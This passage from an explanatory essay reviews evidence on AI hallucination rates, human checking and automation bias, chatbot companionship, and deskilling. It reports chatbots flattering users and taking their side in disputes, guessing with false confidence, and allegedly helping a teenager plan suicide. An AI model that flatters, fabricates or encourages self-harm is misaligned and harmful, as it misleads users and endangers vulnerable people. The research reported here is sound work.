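*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is more than the zero it gets for "I don't know" only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3). A model that is 60 per cent confident would then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should admit that it doesn't know. The table shows the same model under other penalties.

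| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering at 60% confidence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Say "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Say "I don't know" |

The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right is worth making in a pub quiz, but it could be fatal for the man who wants to know whether his two drugs are safe together. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for existing tests to state the threshold, so that a model can adjust to it. They do not report an experiment showing that this would reduce guessing, and it could only work if models can estimate how likely their answers are to be right. There is some evidence that they can. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned internally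 to the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, though they matched less well afterwards.

Some errors occur even when no fact is missing from the training text. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The question contains the answer, but the network receives tokens such as "EEP" instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in steps, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. V3's error was a small failure of functional understanding, which a better method fixed.

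### How often they guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they guess when they do not know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of 6,000 hard questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models have to answer from memory, without searching the web. The company instructs them to answer only if they are confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined to answer.

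In late 2026 the rates of leading models ranged from 4 per cent, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, to 59 per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The lower figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, and the higher from Artificial Analysis' "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026).

The 59 per cent is a share of the questions the model fails to get right, not of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 per cent of all questions correctly, the best accuracy on the current test. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gives wrong answers to about 12 per cent of the questions. That is more than half of those it fails to get right. It often guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but it has fewer such questions than other models.

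A low rate can also be misleading. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8 per cent. If it knew a fifth of the answers (an invented figure), it would answer about 26 per cent of the questions and get about a quarter of those wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 13 per cent of the questions it answers wrong, ignoring partly correct answers. The share of a model's answers that are wrong is a better guide to whether to believe one, and it depends on both how much the model knows and how readily it guesses.

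The spread in hallucination rates counts against the view that hallucination follows inevitably from a lack of understanding. If it did, systems that all lack understanding should hallucinate at similar rates, or the more capable ones should at least hallucinate less. But a tiny model guesses far less readily than some of the best models. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* rankings, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. Jackson and colleagues also found in 2025 that a model's general ability did not reliably predict a low rate. The readiness to guess looks more like a tendency that developers can train into or out of a model.

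A critic could correctly reply that a model that has learned to withhold answers still doesn't understand the subject. But hallucinations are dangerous because of their false confidence, which developers can apparently reduce without settling what the model understands.

The car wash question gives the critic a better reply. Models seem to have learned the relevant fact but fail to use it, so training them to admit ignorance would not prevent the mistake. The Artificial Analysis test would not detect it either, because its questions cover names, dates and numbers.

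### Courts, newsrooms and patients

The best record of harm comes from the law, because judges publish their decisions. In 2023, two lawyers in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received a reply confirming that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on invented material. It had passed 500 entries by November 2025, when he was adding several a day. Even at two a day, it would pass 1,200 within a year. Many entries involve people who represented themselves and might have had no help without AI.

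These numbers show that the problem is common, but not what share of court filings it affects, since nobody knows how many people used AI without making such a mistake. The database also leaves out fabrications nobody noticed. Invented cases are among the easiest hallucinations to catch because the other side usually looks them up, but a chatbot's misdescription of a real case is harder to spot.

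Giving a model access to a legal database helps, but not enough to prevent hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, counting answers that cited a real source for something it did not support. Kalai and colleagues note that search does not remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful. Their explanation would lead one to expect this result, though newer tools may do better.

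The largest study of AI answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that 45 per cent had at least one significant problem, 31 per cent had serious problems with sources, such as a missing or misleading reference, and 20 per cent contained major inaccuracies. Some assistants named Francis as the current pope several weeks after he died.

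The 45 per cent figure includes answers that were accurate but badly sourced, and the broadcasters who marked the answers have an interest in how AI companies use their work. The study also measured the quality of answers, not their effect on readers. Counting inaccuracies doesn't distinguish between naming the wrong man as pope, which will usually do little harm, and making a false claim about where to vote, which could keep someone from voting.

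Mistakes can do far more damage in medicine, where they often arise in the conversation between the user and the model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes a trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read about someone with symptoms and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

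When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, and they were no better than the control group at this or at choosing what to do. Participants often left out important symptoms, and often failed to pick out the right suggestion when the model made one. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain in similar terms, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

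So a model can have the medical knowledge and still be of little use to a patient. A good doctor asks about what the patient has left out, which requires understanding both the illness and the person describing it. One could call the models' failure to ask a lack of functional understanding. But the models in this trial dated from 2024, and a newer one that asks more questions might close much of the gap without any change in its medical knowledge.

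The trial used invented patients, so it does not show how many real ones chatbots have harmed, and nobody has a reliable count. In one case, described by doctors in Seattle in 2025, a 60-year-old man replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He became paranoid, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors did not have a record of his conversation, so they could not tell exactly what advice he had received. A full account would also have to include people whom a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor in time, but such cases rarely appear in medical journals.

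### Does a human check work?

Companies and governments usually respond to these errors by requiring a person to check the machine's output. The ship incident seems to support this practice because people caught the mistake, but they caught it only after others had let it through and aircraft were in the air.

Experiments show that people checking an answer can easily accept a mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast X-rays alongside a category that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the categories wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the category was correct, and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their figure still fell from 82 to 45 per cent.

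Training may not prevent people from trusting confident mistakes. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken 20 hours of instruction in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor worked through six cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

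Neither experiment shows that doctors would do better without AI. Both contained far more errors than a good system would make, and neither had a group that worked unaided. Whether the help is worth having depends on how often it is right. Suppose correct advice raises a doctor's accuracy by *g* points, wrong advice lowers it by *l* points, and the advice is right with probability *a*. The doctor gains overall if

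*a* × *g* > (1 − *a*) × *l*.

If correct advice adds 5 points and wrong advice subtracts 50, the system has to be right more than about 91 per cent of the time to help overall. A doctor with automation bias can therefore still make fewer mistakes than before, if the system is right often enough.

People can also distrust a system too much. In the trial that Lin describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 did little better than doctors without it, though GPT-4 alone beat both groups. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a problem for anyone who relies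 on human checking as a permanent remedy, because AI is becoming better than people at many tasks.

Checking also gets harder as mistakes become rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task like screening luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. If people who check a chatbot's answers behave in the same way, they would miss 35 errors in 1,000 answers if half were wrong, and 3 if only 10 were wrong. The more accurate chatbot is still much safer, but its error rate is down fifty-fold while the number of errors that get past the checker is down only about twelve-fold. People will probably also use it for more tasks, and more serious ones.

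People can check a machine's conclusion best when they have something else to compare it with. A lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes. The officials who stopped the boarding went back to the underlying intelligence, while the commanders before them had only the report. A patient at home can usually compare the answer only with another search, and an employee who must approve hundreds of answers a day has no time to check them. Doctors who rely on AI for years may also lose some of the skill they need to check it.

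Requiring a signature can make matters worse if it lets an organisation buy a system it would otherwise consider too unreliable. In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly could not do the job the policies gave them, and that the policies made flawed systems look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to show that the oversight works before they adopt a system. For the military, that might mean planting false reports to see how many the analysts catch.

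### Breast screening in Sweden

AI support has also produced better results in tests that included the people using it. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women compared this with a system in which software first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked on the images.

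Gommers and colleagues reported in "Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening..." (January 2026) that screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial.

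Detecting more cancers at screening is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused trouble. The researchers therefore also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, many of which are fast-growing or were missed at the earlier one. These were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that the new arrangement is at least as safe as two radiologists and takes much less of their time, but weaker evidence that it will save lives.

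The software is not a language model, and hardly anyone would claim that it understands cancer. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment deferred to wrong suggestions about the same kind of image, so automation bias may well have led to some mistakes in Sweden too, but it did not cancel out the benefit. The software was accurate enough on the women it was used for, the radiologists could see the X-rays themselves, and a second radiologist looked at the cases most likely to be cancer.

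The Swedish researchers could also find out which women later turned out to have cancer. Nobody checks what happens to most people who ask a chatbot about a headache, and the chatbot's developer seldom learns whether the advice was right. Hospitals that want patients to use such systems could run similar trials with real patients and record what happens to them afterwards.

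## What happens when people believe a chatbot understands them?

People who ask a chatbot about a break-up or a quarrel with a sister often want to feel understood as well as get advice. A chatbot can make them feel understood whether or not it understands anything, and critics think this is dangerous even when its advice is factually correct. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, not products sold as companions.

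### ELIZA

In 1966 Weizenbaum published an account of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, usually in the role of a psychotherapist. It found the keyword in each sentence that its script ranked highest, then used that keyword's rule to split the sentence into parts and fit some of them into a ready-made reply. For example, from "It seems that you hate me", the program took the words between "you" and "me" and put them into "What makes you think I … you". It also changed "my" to "your" and "me" to "you". When it couldn't process a sentence, it replied with a set phrase such as "Please go on", according to the podcast 99% Invisible.

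The Guardian (2023) reprinted part of the sample conversation Weizenbaum published. The user typed that men were all alike, and ELIZA asked in what way. When she wrote "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", it replied "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". Nothing in the program represented a boyfriend. ELIZA's role as a therapist hid this well, because patients expect a therapist to ask about things any adult already knows.

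Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. She may only have wanted to keep her private life from her boss, but Weizenbaum concluded that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", a remark the science writer James Gleick quotes in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*.

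### What chatbots have gained since

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines the ELIZA effect as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its workings justify. By that definition, crediting a modern chatbot with understanding is not always a mistake, because today's systems, unlike ELIZA, have internal models of some subjects. A woman who thinks a chatbot has followed her account of her divorce may be right in the functional sense. She could still be wrong to think that it feels for her or cares how things turn out.

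Cappelen and Dever argue that ELIZA can't keep up the appearance of conversation for long, while a language model can. Freire and colleagues answer that models become less accurate in long conversations, and that better performance could simply strengthen the illusion.

Developers have also added features that ELIZA lacked. Many chatbots store details about a user and bring them up weeks later, and some speak aloud. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle describes a 2024 OpenAI model whose voice catches in a way that sounds like concern.

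Training pushes in the same direction, because people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale for behaviour such as expressing emotion and showing personal interest in the user. The scores rose by nearly a point a year.

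### Who is deceiving whom?

In a 2023 essay in The Atlantic, Dennett called programs that pass for human "counterfeit people" and compared making them to forging money. Forged banknotes harm more people than those who accept them, because they make everyone less willing to trust real ones. Dennett wanted companies to mark AI output so that people could recognise it, and the law to punish those that passed it off as human. His argument applies even if the programs are intelligent, since a more convincing forgery does more damage.

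Turkle's book *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) focuses on the person talking to the chatbot. In *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (2026), she told Harvard Gazette that using the first person is the "original sin of chatbots", because there is no "I" there. Even after the best conversation, she said, a chatbot "doesn't care if you cook pasta or kill yourself". She also accuses governments of cutting money for therapy and social work while technology companies offer chatbots to the people who lose those services, a criticism that would apply even if chatbots did care.

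*The dangerous illusion that AI understands, thinks and cares* (Hannah Yee-Fen Lim, 2026) also puts deception first among the ethical concerns. Lim, who teaches business law in Singapore, partly blames everyday vocabulary. She would call a hallucination an error, and she would not call an AI system a teammate, just as people did not call steam engines teammates.

Gleick tells his readers that the chatbot is lying to them, but lying requires an intention to mislead, which a chatbot with no mind cannot have. The charge makes better sense against companies. Gleick quotes an advertisement from Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, for bots that "hear you, understand you, and remember you". The claim about remembering is literally true of a system that stores what users type, and the claim about understanding may be partly true. The advertisement misleads most by implying that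 someone on the other side cares.

### Dawkins and Claudia

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins published two essays in May 2026 about his conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In *When Dawkins met Claude*, Dawkins (2026) based his argument on the Turing test, in which a judge questions a machine by text and tries to tell it from a person. He wrote that the longer and more searching the questioning a machine withstands, the more confident we should be that it is conscious. Claude had written him sonnets on the Forth Bridge in the styles of several poets. He also found its comments on his unpublished novel so subtle that he told it "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!"

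In *Richard Dawkins and The Claude Delusion*, Marcus replied that Claude's words imitate what people write and do not report inner states. A language model mentions its children because parents wrote about theirs. He added that Turing had asked about intelligence, and that a chess computer can be intelligent in some sense without being conscious.

Marcus is right that training on human writing makes a chatbot's descriptions of an inner life unreliable as evidence of consciousness. A system that has learned from millions of first-person accounts will write fluently about an inner life whether or not it has one. This removes Dawkins's reason for thinking that Claude is conscious, but it doesn't prove that Claude isn't. Marcus also repeats his 2022 claim about an earlier Google model that such systems have no coherent understanding of the world, and insists that every word applies to Claude.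 This claim concerns functional understanding, not consciousness, and the internal models that researchers have found in language models count against it.

Dawkins conflates the same things in the opposite direction. He infers consciousness from a chatbot's good comments on a novel, and then friendship from consciousness. But a system could understand the novel without feeling anything, and could have feelings without caring about the novelist.

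In *When Claudia met Claudius* (2026), Dawkins describes testing Claude for flattery. He asked one new copy whether Donald Trump was the worst president in American history, and another whether Trump was the best. Both gave much the same noncommittal answer. This is a sensible test of whether a model gives in to a leading question from a stranger, but it can't detect flattery that develops over three days of conversation. Dawkins had already compared Claude's reluctance to give opinions to that of a cabinet minister toeing the party line. When he told "Claudia", his name for the copy he knew best, about the two answers, it replied that it was embarrassed by them, which may itself have been the kind of flattery he was testing for.

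Dawkins then passed letters between Claudia and a second copy, "Claudius". An automatic reminder appeared about the risk of losing one's bearings in long conversations. In its next letter, Claudius took the reminder seriously, but added that a shared delusion needs a vulnerable human and that Richard "was never that human". Dawkins wrote that he was not sure what the reminder was about. Ordinary failures did not put him off either. Both copies wished him good night in the morning, and Claudius spent hours failing to diagnose a faulty hearing aid that a specialist fixed at once.

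The education researcher Punya Mishra (2026), in *Look What You Made Me Do*, concludes that if a chatbot could charm Richard Dawkins, no one else will be able to resist. Dawkins's experience shows that a scientific education and a lifetime of scepticism are not enough to protect someone, but one case cannot show that everyone is vulnerable, and his expertise is in evolution, not language models. Technical knowledge is not enough either, judging by Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who decided in 2022 that a model he was testing was sentient.

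### Loneliness

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, apparently because people felt heard. Talking to the companion helped more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, people who texted daily with a randomly assigned human became less lonely than people who texted with a chatbot, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

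Chatbots designed for therapy may do better. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth reported a trial of one they had built, Therabot, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, those who used it had improved more than those on a waiting list. But a waiting list does not control for the effect of attention or hope, and staff monitored the conversations, which does not happen for most people who confide in ChatGPT.

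Other trials found little effect in either direction. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day with people who played word games. Over three weeks the chatbot made no significant difference to loneliness or social health.

Kirk and colleagues ran the most informative trial. They changed a model's internal numbers to make its replies warmer or cooler. Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The estimated effect of the warm versions on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

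People still grew attached. Their sadness when the conversations ended rose by about 2 points each week, and it rose faster with the warm versions. Over the same weeks, they felt less understood. Almost a quarter of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm version rather than politics with a cool one.

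The warm versions also raised people's belief that AI is really conscious by about 5 points out of 100, though a single conversation did not. So repeated conversations can help create the belief, as they seem to have done for Dawkins. But people grew more attached while feeling less understood, which counts against the idea that attachment depends mainly on being fooled into thinking the chatbot understands them.

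Heavy users are lonelier, though the chatbot may not be the cause. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent the most time on it ended up lonelier and saw less of other people, even after accounting for their loneliness and social contact at the start. The researchers assigned each person a type of conversation and either text or voice, but participants chose how long to talk, and people having a bad month may have talked more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but there was no chatbot-free group for comparison, so the drop could have been seasonal.

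Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained use went with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with people in person. Use that was one standard deviation higher went with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time, and one standard deviation less in-person time went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplied together, these give a very small link of roughly 0.02. The researchers measured in-person time and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered that survey.

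In a 2025 survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used a companion chatbot, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. The trials make a large effect on the average user unlikely, at least over a few weeks, but they provide much less evidence about a 14-year-old who talks to a chatbot for hours every night.

### Taking the user's side

The evidence of causation is stronger for flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common it is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. For every post, the forum's users had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time. Reddit voters can misjudge a dispute, but they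 are unlikely to have been wrong about half of these writers.

The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own, either with a flattering model or with one that was willing to disagree. After eight exchanges, the people who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. An earlier draft by Cheng and colleagues suggests one reason is that the flattering model mentioned the other person less often.

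The study measured intentions, so it doesn't show how many people failed to apologize. But it assigned participants to the models at random, which means the flattery caused the difference.

In a further experiment, the researchers showed 801 people AI-written replies, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. The label made no significant difference to how much flattery swayed them. In another experiment, it also made no difference whether the reply was warm and chatty or neutral and machine-like. This harm therefore does not seem to depend on the ELIZA effect, because people who are told they were right tend to believe it whether they think a person or an AI is telling them.

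### Delusions, suicides and lawsuits

The worst harms are the hardest to count. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures don't measure how many of those people were in trouble because of the chatbot.

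Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 following months of intimate conversations with one of its chatbots. The company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what had caused his death. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. Chat logs record exactly what a chatbot wrote to someone before they died, but nobody can tell from them whether the person would have lived without the chatbot.

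Some users have become convinced that a chatbot was revealing secret truths or had chosen them for a mission. Kitson (2026), in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, reports that researchers at Oxford and University College London warned in 2025 of a "feedback loop" between chatbots and psychosis. A user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot agrees and elaborates, and the user returns more certain. The flattery experiments make this plausible, since one short conversation shifted the judgment of ordinary adults. But people with psychosis had delusions about radio and television too, and doctors' reports of individual patients cannot show how often a chatbot started a delusion and how often it became part of an existing one.

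The benefits of companion chatbots are as hard to count as the deaths linked to them. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 students who used the companion app Replika, 3 per cent volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. They may be right, but the survey had no comparison group, so it can't establish that Replika was the cause.

### Does it help to know that it's a machine?

Lawmakers have mostly responded with disclosure rules. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to tell users that they are not human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. A California law in force since January 2026 requires a notice wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and regular reminders for users known to be minors. Both states also require a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The EU's AI Act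 requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless it is obvious. China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft would have required companies to prompt users to take a break after two hours.

Disclosing that a chatbot is a program corrects a false belief that children sometimes hold. Kitson reports interviews with parents whose children were convinced that there was a person inside the computer or phone. Most adults, however, already know that ChatGPT is a program. Freire and colleagues compare their experience to still seeing a face in a cloud while knowing it's only a cloud. They call the equivalent with words "linguistic pareidolia". On this view, people respond to fluent, attentive language as the work of a mind because, until recently, only minds produced it.

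*I know very well, but all the same…*, a November 2026 essay from 4TU.Ethics, argues that lessons in how chatbots work address the wrong problem, because the trouble often lies in what people want. Someone who longs for company at two in the morning will still long for it after learning how chatbots work.

Both arguments are convincing about how people feel, but less so about how they act. People cry at films but don't act as though the events were real. Similarly, a user might enjoy a chatbot's sympathy while remembering that it has only one spouse's account of the marriage. Teaching people that chatbots tend to agree with them might therefore help more than reminding them that chatbots aren't human. The experiments with labels tested only the reminder.

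Some evidence supports making chatbots less humanlike. Kirk and colleagues found that people gradually came to like the cooler versions, which caused less attachment and seemed just as helpful. But the coldest version was too cold, as nearly 16 per cent of the people who chose to say goodbye to it felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions. Memory, which critics often single out, mostly had no effect in the trial. A plainer style also won't fix flattery, since flattery worked as well in a neutral tone as in a warm one. To fix that, developers would have to change what the model tells people.

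Age limits protect minors, about whom the trials offer the least reassurance because they studied adults. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. Such limits depend on age checks, which are easy to get wrong and require adults to prove their age. Teenagers shut out of a companion app can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot.

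### If the chatbot did understand

Better functional understanding would prevent some of this. In 2025 Jared Moore and colleagues tested chatbots with a message in which someone said they had just lost their job and asked which bridges in New York were especially tall. Some simply listed bridges, a failure similar to the one at the car wash. A system that understood a quarrel properly would also notice that the other person had a case.

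If developers reward a model for approval, understanding the user better helps it win that approval. The European's *AI does not need consciousness to manipulate us* similarly argues that a machine needs only to imitate emotion skilfully to influence people's emotions.

In Kirk's trial, the warmest version was less popular than the moderately warm one, apparently because people dislike too much affection from a machine. That dislike gave users some protection, but a system that understood each user well could learn how much warmth that person would accept, what they were ashamed of and when they were about to leave.

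Turkle's complaint would also apply even if chatbots did understand people, since understanding someone is not the same as caring about them. But people also rely on professionals who may not care about them very much. A therapist has a duty to the patient, can lose her licence, and is supposed to help the patient reach the point of no longer needing her. A company that charges by the month for a companion has a reason to keep its users needing it. It could at least stop training its models on how people feel at the end of one conversation, and find out how they are a month later.

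## Does relying on AI weaken people's own understanding?

A student who copies a correct solution from a chatbot has the right answer but may have learned nothing. Some critics fear the same could happen across whole professions, which would produce more answers that fewer people understand. Doctors could lose skills they once had, students could fail to acquire them, and both could believe they understand more than they do. This could happen even if the AI made no mistakes, so more accurate systems would not prevent it.

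### Borrowed understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, explain how relying on AI could weaken scientists' own understanding. Nobody can master everything, so people rely on what others know, and they are bad at telling where their own knowledge stops. In one experiment Messeri and Crockett cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. In other experiments, people overestimated their own knowledge after searching the internet for explanations or answering test questions with AI.

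A scientist who trains a network to predict a phenomenon with 97 per cent accuracy might wrongly conclude that she understands the phenomenon. The network that predicted orbits almost perfectly did so without finding Newton's law. Messeri and Crockett also warn that scientists may drift towards questions that suit AI and forget the others. For example, psychologists who replace human volunteers with simulated ones will tend to study questions a simulation can answer. Scientists may also treat a tool as neutral when it reflects its training data and its developers' choices.

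The article is an argument and does not measure how often scientists make these mistakes. Later evidence supports the warning about narrower research. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6 per cent. The scientists who took up AI may already have been more productive, and a field can gain from concentrating on fewer topics. The study does not show whether anyone understood less.

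### Doctors with the software switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, gives the results. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. That is a fall of 6 points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

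The researchers compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so something besides AI use may have changed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, and the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with the software on, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before the software arrived. That suggests a change in the patients or the working conditions, though doctors who had stopped looking carefully might also do worse with the software on.

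*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the percentage of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma (in the Polish study) or a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (in the Norwegian trial).

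| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after working with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group's results differed significantly between the two periods without AI. When the Polish doctors worked without the software, they were still using it for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

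The Norwegian trial could have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall in the odds of finding a polyp to 0.76 times their earlier level. That would mean a drop from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss. By contrast, a Polish study by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with the software later did better on their own. But the study covered only six doctors, and differences in talent could explain the result.

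Deskilling among doctors is therefore plausible, but one study with several other explanations does not establish it.

### Getting the answer or getting a hint

The evidence about learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign students to use AI and then test them without it. In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. During mathematics practice, some students used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a version that had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common errors, and instructions to give hints rather than answers. A comparison group had only their books and notes.

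The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, and the tutor raised them by 127 per cent. In an exam without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the comparison group, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the comparison group. The chatbot students did not think they had done worse, and the tutor students thought they had done better. This is close to the mistake Messeri and Crockett describe, and here the researchers could check the students' beliefs against their exam marks.

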